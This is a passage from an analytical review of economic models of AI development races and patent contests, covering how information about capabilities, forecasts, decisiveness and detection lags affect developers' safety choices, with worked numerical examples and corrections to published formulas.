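In both races, the teams do best when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, so information about standing has negative value. In the first race, learning their own capabilities leaves each team 0.17 worse off, and making those capabilities public leaves each another 0.04 worse off. In the second, learning their own capabilities leaves each team 0.42 worse off, but making them public then recovers 0.10 of that loss.

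Under private information, a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, but this matters only if its rival is even weaker. Under public information, the risk is high when the teams are close in capability, however capable they are. Suppose that the teams in the first race have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk is 5%. If both capabilities are public, the winner chooses a safety level of only 0.1, equal to the gap between the teams, and the risk is 90%. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, however, the risk is 40% under private information and zero under public information, because the weaker team knows that cutting corners would not give it a worthwhile chance of winning.

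In the second race, μ and e are both half as large. The risk under public information is unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of e to μ, but private information becomes much more dangerous. The most capable team possible now has x = 1 and chooses a safety of only two thirds, since it cannot tell how far ahead it is. Under public information, a quarter of these races have a gap large enough for full safety.

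For two teams and μ between e and 1 + e, the formulas make public information riskier than private exactly when

(1 − e/μ)³ > (1 − e)/(1 + e).

High enmity makes the right-hand side small, so public information tends to be more dangerous than private information between bitter rivals. It also tends to be more dangerous when capability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues explain that two strong teams are often close together, but it is rare for both to be weak. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1% under private information and 10% under public information.

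A lack of information reduces risk less when more teams compete. In a race with five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 60% with no information and about 67% in each of the other two conditions. A team that wins only a fifth of the time faces less danger from its own corner-cutting, so it cuts more corners even when it knows nothing. Under private information, extra teams can make the race safer if μ is large, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. For example, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

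### Ignorance of one's own capability

The zeros in the table require every team to be ignorant of its own capability. Withholding a public forecast can't produce that ignorance, because a developer learns about its own capability by training and testing its models. The zeros are therefore not a reason for forecasters to stay silent.

Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption by pointing to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations had a clear idea of their resources but didn't know how hard AI would be or which route would lead there, so they could not tell what those resources were worth. On this reading, developers could learn something about their own standing from a forecast that identified the right route. For instance, a company with many chips and few new ideas would learn that it was in a strong position if the forecast showed that chips were enough. But companies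 would presumably learn much of this from their own experiments.

The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and neither is safer in both races. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They add that secrecy may make it harder to build trust, and that this could matter more than secrecy's direct effect on the race if the teams are trying to reach an agreement.

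### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is minute. That is what makes two close rivals so dangerous, since each can turn a sure defeat into a sure victory by giving up slightly more safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the certain victory with a probability. They study two states, and if a state's score (capability minus safety) is k, it wins with probability

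1 / (1 + exp(−m(k − k′))),

where k′ is its rival's score. The number m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Two equally capable states that know they are equal show the effect most clearly. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and each extra win is worth es. The cost is again ε/2. Both states therefore choose

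s = 2/(em),

up to a maximum of 1. In a perfectly decisive race, such rivals give up all their safety. At m = 2 they are fully safe, whatever their enmity, because cutting corners buys too small a chance of winning.

Noise also has a drawback, because it sometimes lets the weaker and less careful state win. The table shows the risk of disaster in the same contest for three publicly known gaps when enmity is 0.9.

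| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Perfectly decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Low decisiveness helps a great deal when rivals are close and does some harm when the leader is far ahead. Its overall effect on a race depends on how often each case occurs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues state their main results in five propositions. With no information, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which both states choose

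s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

or full safety if this exceeds 1, where F is the distribution of capability once luck is added to it. As decisiveness rises, F(μ) − F(0) approaches 1 and the expression becomes μ/(2e), as before. The second proposition gives a formula for private information, under which more capable states choose more safety. The third establishes a single equilibrium for public information. It has no simple formula except in the perfectly decisive limit, so they compute it numerically.

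The other two propositions compare risks. Proposition 4 states that, with no information or private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, the paper proves only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. Under Proposition 5, having no information is at least as safe as having private information, and whether private or public information is safer depends on m.

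They illustrate the results with a race in which μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Having no information is safest in this race. Private information is the most dangerous until decisiveness reaches about 6, after which public information is. They conclude that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this result to differences in how quickly states respond to noise. Two states that know they are close in capability gain much less from a small cut in safety once luck matters, so both soon become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly. They also use these ideas to interpret several historical weapons races, including some in which a state wrongly believed it was far behind.

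If the conclusion is right, it greatly narrows the information hazard that Armstrong and colleagues identified. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that AI laboratories regularly published their results while investing heavily in safety research, contrary to what the decisive model predicts. This is suggestive, but low enmity or uncertainty about who was ahead could also explain it.

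### Problems with the published formulas

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for when public information is riskier than private information in a perfectly decisive race. As printed, it requires

μ > ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e).

This doesn't match the closed forms of Armstrong and colleagues, which give a square where the printed condition has a cube:

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

The first race in the earlier table shows the error in the printed condition. With e = 1, that condition makes public information riskier only if μ exceeds 3, but public information is already riskier at μ = 2, with a risk of 42% compared with 33%. Even the corrected condition applies only when μ is at least 1 + e.

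In the illustrated race, μ is below 1 + e, so the condition with (1 − e/μ)³ applies instead. Its two sides are almost equal, at 0.0527 and 0.0526. A perfectly decisive race therefore carries a risk of about 49.5% with either private or public information, compared with 20% with no information. Any extra danger from publication in this example must come from races that are decisive but not perfectly so. This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' remark that the risk under public information falls slightly as m rises beyond 20.

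The formula for private information raises a more serious doubt. When μ is close to zero, both states have practically the same capability, so there is nothing to learn and the three conditions should give the same result. At m = 4 and e = 1, equilibrium safety is 0.5 with either no information or public information, but the printed formula for private information gives about 0.35. The formula therefore seems to overstate the risk when luck plays a part.

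The error looks large enough to change the main conclusion. For the illustrated race at m = 5, the printed formula gives a risk of about 40% under private information, just above the 39% under public information. But a numerical solution of the contest as the paper describes it, with capability simplified to five evenly spaced levels, gives only about 30% under private information. On that calculation, public information is still riskier at m = 5, and the change of order at m = 6 comes from the formula rather than the contest.

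The calculation is approximate and covers only one combination of enmity and μ, so it doesn't show that public information is always riskier. The race with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 remains a sound example of public information being safer, and it requires no element of luck. But the claim that publishing capabilities is safer in all but highly decisive races needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it. The argument that close rivals cut fewer corners when luck matters more is unaffected, since it follows directly from their payoffs.

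### Dangerous losers and worse disasters

In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by defining overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. A losing developer might, for example, cause a disaster by running dangerous tests while developing its own system.

With no information, both states now choose the earlier level of safety multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). When both states matter equally and enmity is 1, this halves their safety. In the perfectly decisive race with μ = 2, the risk with no information rises from zero to 50%. Each state bears the full loss of performance from its own care but receives only part of the benefit. The safety of a race with no information therefore also depends on the loser being harmless.

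Information about danger may make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, in all three information conditions, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same when competitors have more to lose from a disaster on average. They apply this to political systems, assuming that democracies care more about disasters than autocracies do. But the result also suggests that credible news of a worse potential disaster should make competitors more careful, if all of them believe it. That condition matters because a state that cares about disasters will still lower its safety when it faces a rival that cares less.

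### What a forecast could change

In both models, the prize arrives once, at an unspecified time, and each team chooses its level of safety once. The teams cannot learn as they go, respond to a rival that slows down, or make an agreement. A forecast that the prize is two years away rather than twenty would therefore affect the results only if it also changed μ, enmity, decisiveness or what the teams know about each other.

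Decisiveness is the most plausible link between forecasts and safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or feel certain about the main technical questions, probably also believe that the race is decisive. A technology that extends an existing one is likely to be more decisive than one that requires an unknown discovery. If a detailed AI forecast persuades developers that they can reach the prize by spending more on known methods, each may conclude that an extra month of work, or an extra cut in safety, will more reliably bring victory.

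Two equally capable developers who know that they are equal, with an enmity of 0.9, choose a safety of 0.74 at m = 3 and 0.37 at m = 6. A forecast that doubled their estimate of m from 3 to 6 would therefore raise the risk of disaster from 26% to 63%, even if the new estimate was wrong, because developers choose their safety according to the value of m they believe. Neither would gain anything, since each would still win half the time.

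Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded talk of rapid and certain progress may make a race more dangerous. Their example in 2023 was media excitement about large language models, when the forecast in the survey they cited was an even chance that AI would outperform people at all jobs by 2060. In their model, confidence raises risk even when it is justified.

Rapid progress does not necessarily make an early lead decisive. A forecast can give an early date but leave open which approach will work, in which case a small lead today may mean little. It can also give a late date but a clear path. A forecaster worried about encouraging developers to trade safety for speed could publish the date together with the uncertainty about which approach will work and who is likely to get there first. These models cannot show whether readers would take in the uncertainty as readily as the date, which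 would need to be tested empirically.

In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own. That advice applies here because their model assumes that decisiveness is fixed and that both states know it. They suggest further work on races in which decisiveness changes over time or states disagree about it, and an argument about timelines would need to include both possibilities.

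### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

In the models above, the worst outcome of building the AI is a disaster worth 0 to a team, and no team can stay out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) A firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to be first. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI, so the arrival time now depends on the firms' choices.

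The main variable is the number of firms. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the value a firm can expect from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well compete for the prize. The explanation appears in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach.

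In an invented example, three firms race for a prize worth 9, with a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which each loses 20. If there is no catastrophe, each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects 2.4 from the prize and −4 from the catastrophe, or −1.6 overall. If one firm withdraws and the risk falls to 15%, that firm expects −3. All three would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would give each of them 0, but no firm gains by withdrawing alone.

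This limits what information about danger can achieve. Suppose the firms had believed the risk was 10%, so that each expected a gain of 0.7 and the race was worth running. If a convincing public report then doubled the estimate, the race would be worth preventing, but each firm would still take part. The report could still be valuable if it led the firms to support a rule that bound them all. The Harris account quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may call for common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

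Even without a common rule, a firm may benefit from committing to a slower, safer approach if rivals find the promise credible, because they should then slow down as well. Information about the firm's conduct is therefore important. According to the Harris account, more resources per firm can also improve safety when there are few competitors. They always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms.

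*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling deployment as an investment that firms can make now or postpone. For some combinations of payoffs and competitive pressure, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Well-designed legal liability can still deter unsafe deployment by making the firm that deploys bear more of the cost of harm.

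### Adding a calendar

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses actual dates to model the race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory reaches each dangerous level of capability knowing more about how to control it, but it also spends longer at each level.

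In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories cross this period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4%. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The laboratories' impatience and their disregard for the harm they do to one another would account for forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, and Gan attributes the rest to competition for the prize.

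These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose the research share he assumed. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. The result also depends on the assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, removing the competition first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90% in the main scenario.

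The length of the period affects the race in a way that it cannot in the earlier models. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, the laboratories don't choose the assumed research share at any strength of competition. If the strength of competition is instead held at its original value, a shorter period produces a faster race. This gives some support to the idea that a closer prize intensifies racing. However, the laboratories in Gan's model know the length from the start, so the model doesn't directly measure the effect of learning it.

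Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one laboratory can achieve alone. A single laboratory that adopts the pace of the common rule achieves much less than the rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. How they respond depends on how the prize is divided.

His most surprising result is that if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory can get ahead, because any advance immediately belongs to everyone, along with the danger it brings. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that two teams that know they are equal give up all their safety. Those teams share only their capability scores, so each knows how close its rival is but can still get ahead by cutting corners.

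Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this ideal. They are delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. A developer that publishes only its test results gives competitors a reason to hurry without removing its own lead.

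## What observed progress does to effort in patent races and contests

Learning how far ahead or behind they are may lead rivals to work harder or to give up. Economists have studied this mainly in models of patent races and contests. In a patent race, several firms seek the same invention and only the first to find it is rewarded. In a contest, people spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize.

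### Close rivals spend more

In the simplest contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If A spends x, B spends y and A values the prize at V, A's expected payoff is

Vx/(x + y) − x.

A keeps spending until one more unit of effort adds only one unit of expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If both rivals value the prize at 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50, or half the prize's value. If A values it at 100 and B at only 25, A spends 16 and B spends 4, for a total of 20. B spends less because it has less to gain, and A can then spend less because B is a weaker threat. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

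A lead lowers total effort in much the same way. Suppose both rivals value the prize at 100, but A is so far ahead that each unit it spends counts as much as four of B's. Each then spends 16, for a total of 32 instead of the 50 they would spend if neither led, and A wins 80% of the time.

Suppose there is an even chance that the rivals are level and an even chance that one of them, equally likely to be either, has this fourfold advantage. If neither knows their standing, each spends 20.5. If an evaluator publishes it, each spends 25 when they are level and 16 when they are not. Average spending is still 20.5, but more of it now goes into close races and less into lopsided ones. That would make an AI race more dangerous if risk rises more than proportionally with effort.

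The evaluator will still provoke close rivals if it publishes only wide gaps. When it publishes nothing, rivals who know this policy will conclude that they are level, and each will spend 25.

### When a small lead ends the race

Under some conditions, even a tiny lead makes a rival quit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider two firms that become more likely to make a discovery the longer they have worked on it. The patent is valuable enough to support research by one firm but not by two. Firm A starts slightly earlier than firm B.

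If both keep going, A will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in the race worthwhile even against a competitor. From then on A will never quit, so B would lose money by continuing. B foresees this and drops out at the start, although its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as A's.

This argument fails if B can overtake A. If the research has several stages, B may be lucky enough to finish an early stage first, which may even drive A out. B can also catch up before A responds if A learns of B's work only after a delay.

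To study this delay, Fudenberg and colleagues let each firm advance one or two steps per period, with two steps costing more than twice as much as one. Each firm knows what its rival did in earlier periods but not what it is doing now. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step per period. Firms that are level both take two steps per period if the finish is near enough. For example, with a patent worth 100 and costs of 4 for one step and 9 for two, level firms are certain to take two steps per period once ten or fewer steps remain. Doubling the patent's value raises this threshold to 22 steps.

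A firm that is one step behind behaves less predictably. Suppose the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The follower can tie for the patent only if it goes at full speed and the leader doesn't, and a tie is worth 50 to it on average. In equilibrium, the leader goes at full speed 82% of the time, so the follower's expected gain from trying equals its cost of 9. The follower gives up 90% of the time.

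The sooner firms learn of a rival's progress, the smaller the lead needed to end the race. Quicker news can therefore calm a race between unequal firms, because the follower gives up sooner, but it doesn't calm a race between firms that are exactly level. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that when a more valuable patent makes firms compete harder, the extra competition is wasteful unless earlier discovery is worth the cost, since the firms duplicate each other's work.

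### How effort changes as the finish approaches

In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, John Vickers (1985) describes a model he developed with Christopher Harris of a race without luck, in which two firms take turns to move towards a finishing line. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up and the leader continues at its own pace. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the patent, how patient it is and how efficiently it works.

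Luck keeps more of these races alive. In a further model, each firm must complete a given number of steps. A firm that works at rate x has a probability of about x of completing its current step in each short unit of time, and pays x²/2 per unit of time. If both firms have one step left and the patent is worth V, a firm's expected payoff W is

W = (xV − x²/2)/(x + y),

where y is its rival's rate. The firm raises x until the cost of a little more speed, which is x, equals what it would gain by finishing, V − W. Since the firms are in the same position, x = y, which gives x = 2V/3 and W = V/3.

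The same method, applied backwards from the finish, gives each firm's effort for any pair of positions. The table shows effort as a multiple of V, with the leader's effort first. Vickers calculated all the figures except the pair for a leader with two steps left and a follower with four, which follows from his equations.

| Gap between the firms | Leader has two steps left | Leader has one step left |
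|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| One step | 0.31, 0.19 | 0.38, 0.25 |
| Two steps | 0.17, 0.06 | 0.17, 0.07 |

Being nearer the finish raises total effort by 86% when the firms are level, by about a quarter when one is a step ahead, and hardly at all when the gap is two steps. A leader that is one step from the finish when its rival is three steps away wins about 94% of the time, so it has little reason to hurry.

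Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. They show this for a race won by getting a certain number of steps ahead and, under certain conditions, for a race to a fixed finish. In Vickers's version of the steps-ahead race, a leader who is one step ahead works as hard as it would if the firms were level, and the follower works half as hard. When the gap is two steps, the leader's effort is half that of level firms, and the follower's is an eighth of that of level firms. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reach similar conclusions for a two-stage race, in which both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

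But followers don't always slow down. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, shows that a firm that is behind may work to catch up if its past research continues to improve its chances. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, because what it already knows may produce the discovery without much more effort. *Player strength and effort in contests* also casts doubt on the usual prediction that stronger competitors work harder, since weaker ones may try to make up for lower ability.

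Laboratory results are mixed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports that tied players work hardest on average. An earlier experiment, titled *Racing with uncertainty* like Harris and Vickers's own paper, found only limited support for their theory.

### News that a problem can be solved

In these models everyone knows that the invention is possible. When competitors are unsure whether it is, a rival's success can encourage those who have fallen behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) describes two opposing effects. The rival is now further ahead, which lowers the follower's chance of winning. But the rival's success also suggests that the problem is easier than the follower thought, so the follower can expect to solve it sooner.

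Suppose a firm thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain method works. If it does, the firm has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100. The firm's expected winnings are 15 and competing costs 20, so it stays out. Its rival then completes a first stage, which proves that the method works but cuts the firm's chance of winning to 25%. The expected winnings rise to 25, and the firm enters. If the firm had started out 80% sure that the method worked, the same news would have lowered its expected winnings from 40 to 25. With these numbers, the rival's success encourages firms that thought the method had less than a 50% chance of working and discourages firms that thought it had more.

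A company that makes a breakthrough may therefore have a reason to keep it off the market, and Choi suggests this may explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. Firms also learn from the absence of a breakthrough. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) shows that as time passes without success, firms grow more pessimistic, spend less on research and may abandon the race.

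Choi assumes that a firm cannot hide a first-stage success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) drops this assumption and lets firms leave the race at any time. In this model, a firm that succeeds early announces its result, because it is rewarded for doing so and its rival is unlikely to quit soon. A firm that succeeds later stays quiet and hopes its rival will give up, so a lack of announcements late in the race is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

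### What changes when progress is hidden

Visible progress can also make firms stop improving their work too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study firms whose inventions improve at random over time. Each firm decides when to stop and file for a patent, and the first to file has an advantage. If each can see how good the other's invention is, a firm that expects its rival to file at a certain quality wants to file slightly earlier. The rival can anticipate this and file earlier still, so both end up patenting minor improvements.

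Firms wait longer on average when progress is secret than when it is public, because they don't know whether a rival is about to file. They still become more worried as time passes and settle for lower quality. An AI developer choosing when to release a model faces a similar problem. If it can see that a competitor's model is almost ready, it may cut its own testing short to release first.

Hiding a firm's moves can make its rivals act sooner, even where hiding the quality of its work would make them wait. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm knows that its rival has not yet filed. In Bai's (2022) *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, firms can't see whether a rival has already launched, so they have a stronger motive to act first and tend to gather less information before doing so. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty in Information Technology* (Weyant and Yao,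 2005) shows that firms may even hold back together if they can quickly see what their rivals do. Secrecy about capability could therefore make releases less hasty, as long as the releases and the preparations for them remain visible.

News of a rival's breakthrough can also change which kind of research a firm does. In Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, firms can develop a product with an old technology or look for a new one that would make development faster. Suppose, on average, development takes five years with the old technology and one year with the new, and finding the new one takes two and a half years. A firm working alone should look for the new technology. Two rivals that can see each other's progress also start by searching, but if one finds the new technology and the other cannot use it, the other switches to the old one because it no longer has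 time to search. If progress is secret, neither firm can react to the other's discovery.

Firms in the model can also patent the new technology and license it to their rivals. Kim and Poggi show that firms will instead conceal it if the prize is large enough and the law strongly protects a firm that was already using the technology in secret. This is because patenting reveals the breakthrough, which lets the rival adjust its research and demand better terms for a licence. AI developers may therefore reveal less of their progress if they come to believe that the prize is very large, which is when outsiders most want to know about it.

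### Contests that announce or withhold milestones

The organiser of an innovation contest can choose what competitors learn about one another. *Contests for Experimentation* (Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu, 2017) analyses this choice in contests where nobody knows at the start whether the problem can be solved.

For example, suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and each attempt at a solvable problem succeeds 60% of the time. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each can make up to two attempts, which cost 9 apiece. If the organiser announces every result and both firms' first attempts fail, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 14%. Another attempt is then worth at most 8.3, less than the 9 it costs, so both firms stop.

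Hiding the results doesn't help if the first firm to succeed still takes the whole prize. A firm that knows only of its own failure puts the chance that the problem is solvable at 29%. But if it is solvable, the rival has probably won already, so another attempt is worth less than 7. The organiser can fix this by also sharing the prize equally among all firms that succeed by the end. Another attempt is then worth 9.9, so a firm that has failed once tries again. The chance that at least one firm solves a solvable problem rises from 84% to 97%.

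This agrees with Halac, Kartik and Liu's general results. If the winner takes the whole prize, announcing success immediately produces at least as much innovation as any other disclosure policy, but hiding results while also sharing the prize can produce more.

Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir study contests with an intermediate milestone in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019). When the organiser announces that someone has reached the milestone, the others learn that it is possible but also that they are behind. The organiser may do best to stay silent at first, while competitors are still hopeful, and to announce progress later, when their own failures have made them doubtful. Silence raises effort if competitors are more likely to be discouraged by learning how far behind they are than by concluding that the problem is impossible, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

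Papers on contest design usually treat more effort as good, and judge a contest by how likely it is to produce the invention or how soon it does so. Much of their advice has to be reversed when speed creates a risk that everyone shares, as in the AI race models. An organiser worried about that risk would announce failures promptly, because they discourage further attempts, and would be reluctant to announce that a difficult step had proved possible. Simply reversing the advice isn't enough, because the contest models treat effort as a single quantity. A real developer that loses hope of winning might cut its safety research along with its capability research, or move people from one to the other.

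### What a forecast of a near prize would do

Vickers's model predicts that if a public forecast convinces two level rivals that they have one step left instead of two, each raises its effort from 0.36V to 0.67V. If one firm is two steps ahead, the same news has almost no effect on either firm's effort.

Suppose level firms think the prize is equally likely to be one step away or two, and without a forecast they find out which only when one of them completes a step. Without the forecast, each firm works at 0.51V, the same as its average effort with a perfect forecast. Before the forecast's content is known, each firm's expected payoff is 0.30V with or without it, so the forecast is worth nothing to the firms.

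The forecast makes competitors work more slowly on the earlier step and faster on the final one, while leaving their average effort unchanged. If the danger comes mainly from rushing the final step, this makes the race riskier on balance. If the earlier step is just as dangerous, the slower work there offsets some or all of the extra risk, depending on how steeply risk rises with speed.

A forecast that the prize is near may also be news about feasibility, because it often implies that known methods will be enough. It encourages outsiders more than a rival's breakthrough would, because it makes success look more likely without putting them further behind. In the earlier example, a forecast that raised the firm's confidence in the method from 30% to 60% would double the value of competing from 15 to 30, and the firm would enter. If the firm were so far behind that it had only a 10% chance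 of winning even with a method that works, the same forecast would raise the value from 3 to 6, and the firm would still stay out.

The effect of a forecast therefore depends on where rivals think they stand. A forecast that the prize is near is most likely to speed up a race if it is published with a ranking that shows the leaders almost level. A clear leader has less reason to hurry, unless the forecast also suggests that a new approach could let rivals overtake it.

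## Models in which rivals can watch each other slow down

In most of the models so far, a developer that slows down only makes it easier for its rivals to win. But if rivals can see it slow down, and would rather follow than keep racing, one developer's restraint can spread to the others. The strongest formal case for sharing information in an AI race rests on this possibility, and it applies to information about developers' conduct, not to forecasts or rankings.

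### How far a fully visible race goes

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same constant speed. Each firm decides when to stop and cannot restart. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

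A firm whose rival is standing still should keep going as long as its profits grow at a faster rate than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where this stops being true for two equally advanced firms. The proof works backwards from that point. If one firm stops there, the other will stop too, because further progress is no longer worth the danger. Each firm therefore chooses to stop, since doing so ends the danger.

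This limit may still be well beyond the point where the firms would stop if they decided together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress enlarges its market at a rate of 0.3 and, when the firms are level, wins it market share at a rate of 0.5. With perfect observation, the firms stop at the latest when the hazard, which starts at 0.2, reaches 0.8, the sum of these two rates. This upper limit comes after about 3.5 units of time, and the chance of disaster by then is 78%. A second result gives a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Here it comes after about 1.9 units, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. But gains in market share cancel out when both firms advance, so if they could agree on a common stopping point, they would stop when the hazard passed 0.3. That would be after about 1.0 unit, with a 22% chance of disaster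 by then.

### When the news arrives late

The detection lag is the time between when a rival changes course and when others can observe it. Fudenberg and Koh make it random, with a known average. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops first now loses profits because of the rival's progress and still faces the risk of disaster.

Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's, the hazard is always 1, and firms discount the future at 0.1. The hazard is so high that each firm would stop if its rival did. In multiples of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never notices and keeps racing.

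If the average lag is longer than 15 units of time, stopping first is worth less than racing, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. (Equilibria in which they stop also exist.) Fifteen units is a generous allowance, since a race brings disaster after one unit on average. A first stop is worthwhile even if the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster, because safety is worth so much more than racing. In this example the longest average lag at which stopping first pays is

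(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the hazard, α and β are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's on its profits, and r is the discount rate. A more dangerous technology therefore allows slower detection, while impatience and larger gains from progress require it to be faster.

Quicker news also tempts each firm to stop second, since the firm that keeps going gains ground during the lag before it learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a further condition on profits and hazard, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium if detection is fast enough. The firms then overshoot the limit for a fully visible race, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

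### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may instead be reckless and never stop. Two rational firms can then coordinate either by stopping together at an agreed moment or by one stopping first in the hope that the other will notice and follow.

The table uses the same numbers as before and shows the value of each course of action to a rational firm that believes there is only a one-in-twelve chance its rival is rational.

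| Average lag | Stop at the agreed moment | Keep going until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With an average lag of 4, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop at the agreed moment should stop too. With a lag of 2, it does better to keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Since both firms reason this way, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing forever, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Halving the lag from 4 to 2 therefore makes the agreement fail, and restraint becomes possible again only with a much shorter lag.

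Fudenberg and Koh divide trust, the probability each firm gives its rival of being rational, into three zones. At an average detection lag of 2, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a firm would stop first if it were certain that its rival would race until it saw the firm stop, and this limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. When trust is 50%, that probability is at most 4%. As detection improves, the first boundary rises and the second falls until they meet at a lag of about 1.1 and the middle zone disappears. Even instant detection cannot produce restraint if trust is below about 5%.

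These percentages are low because stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing in the model. They are not estimates of how much trust AI developers need. In the model, better monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date even when neither side intends to cheat, because each may want proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. This danger is greatest when trust is low and monitoring is good enough to reward waiting but too slow to make stopping first safe.

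### Keeping pace with safety work

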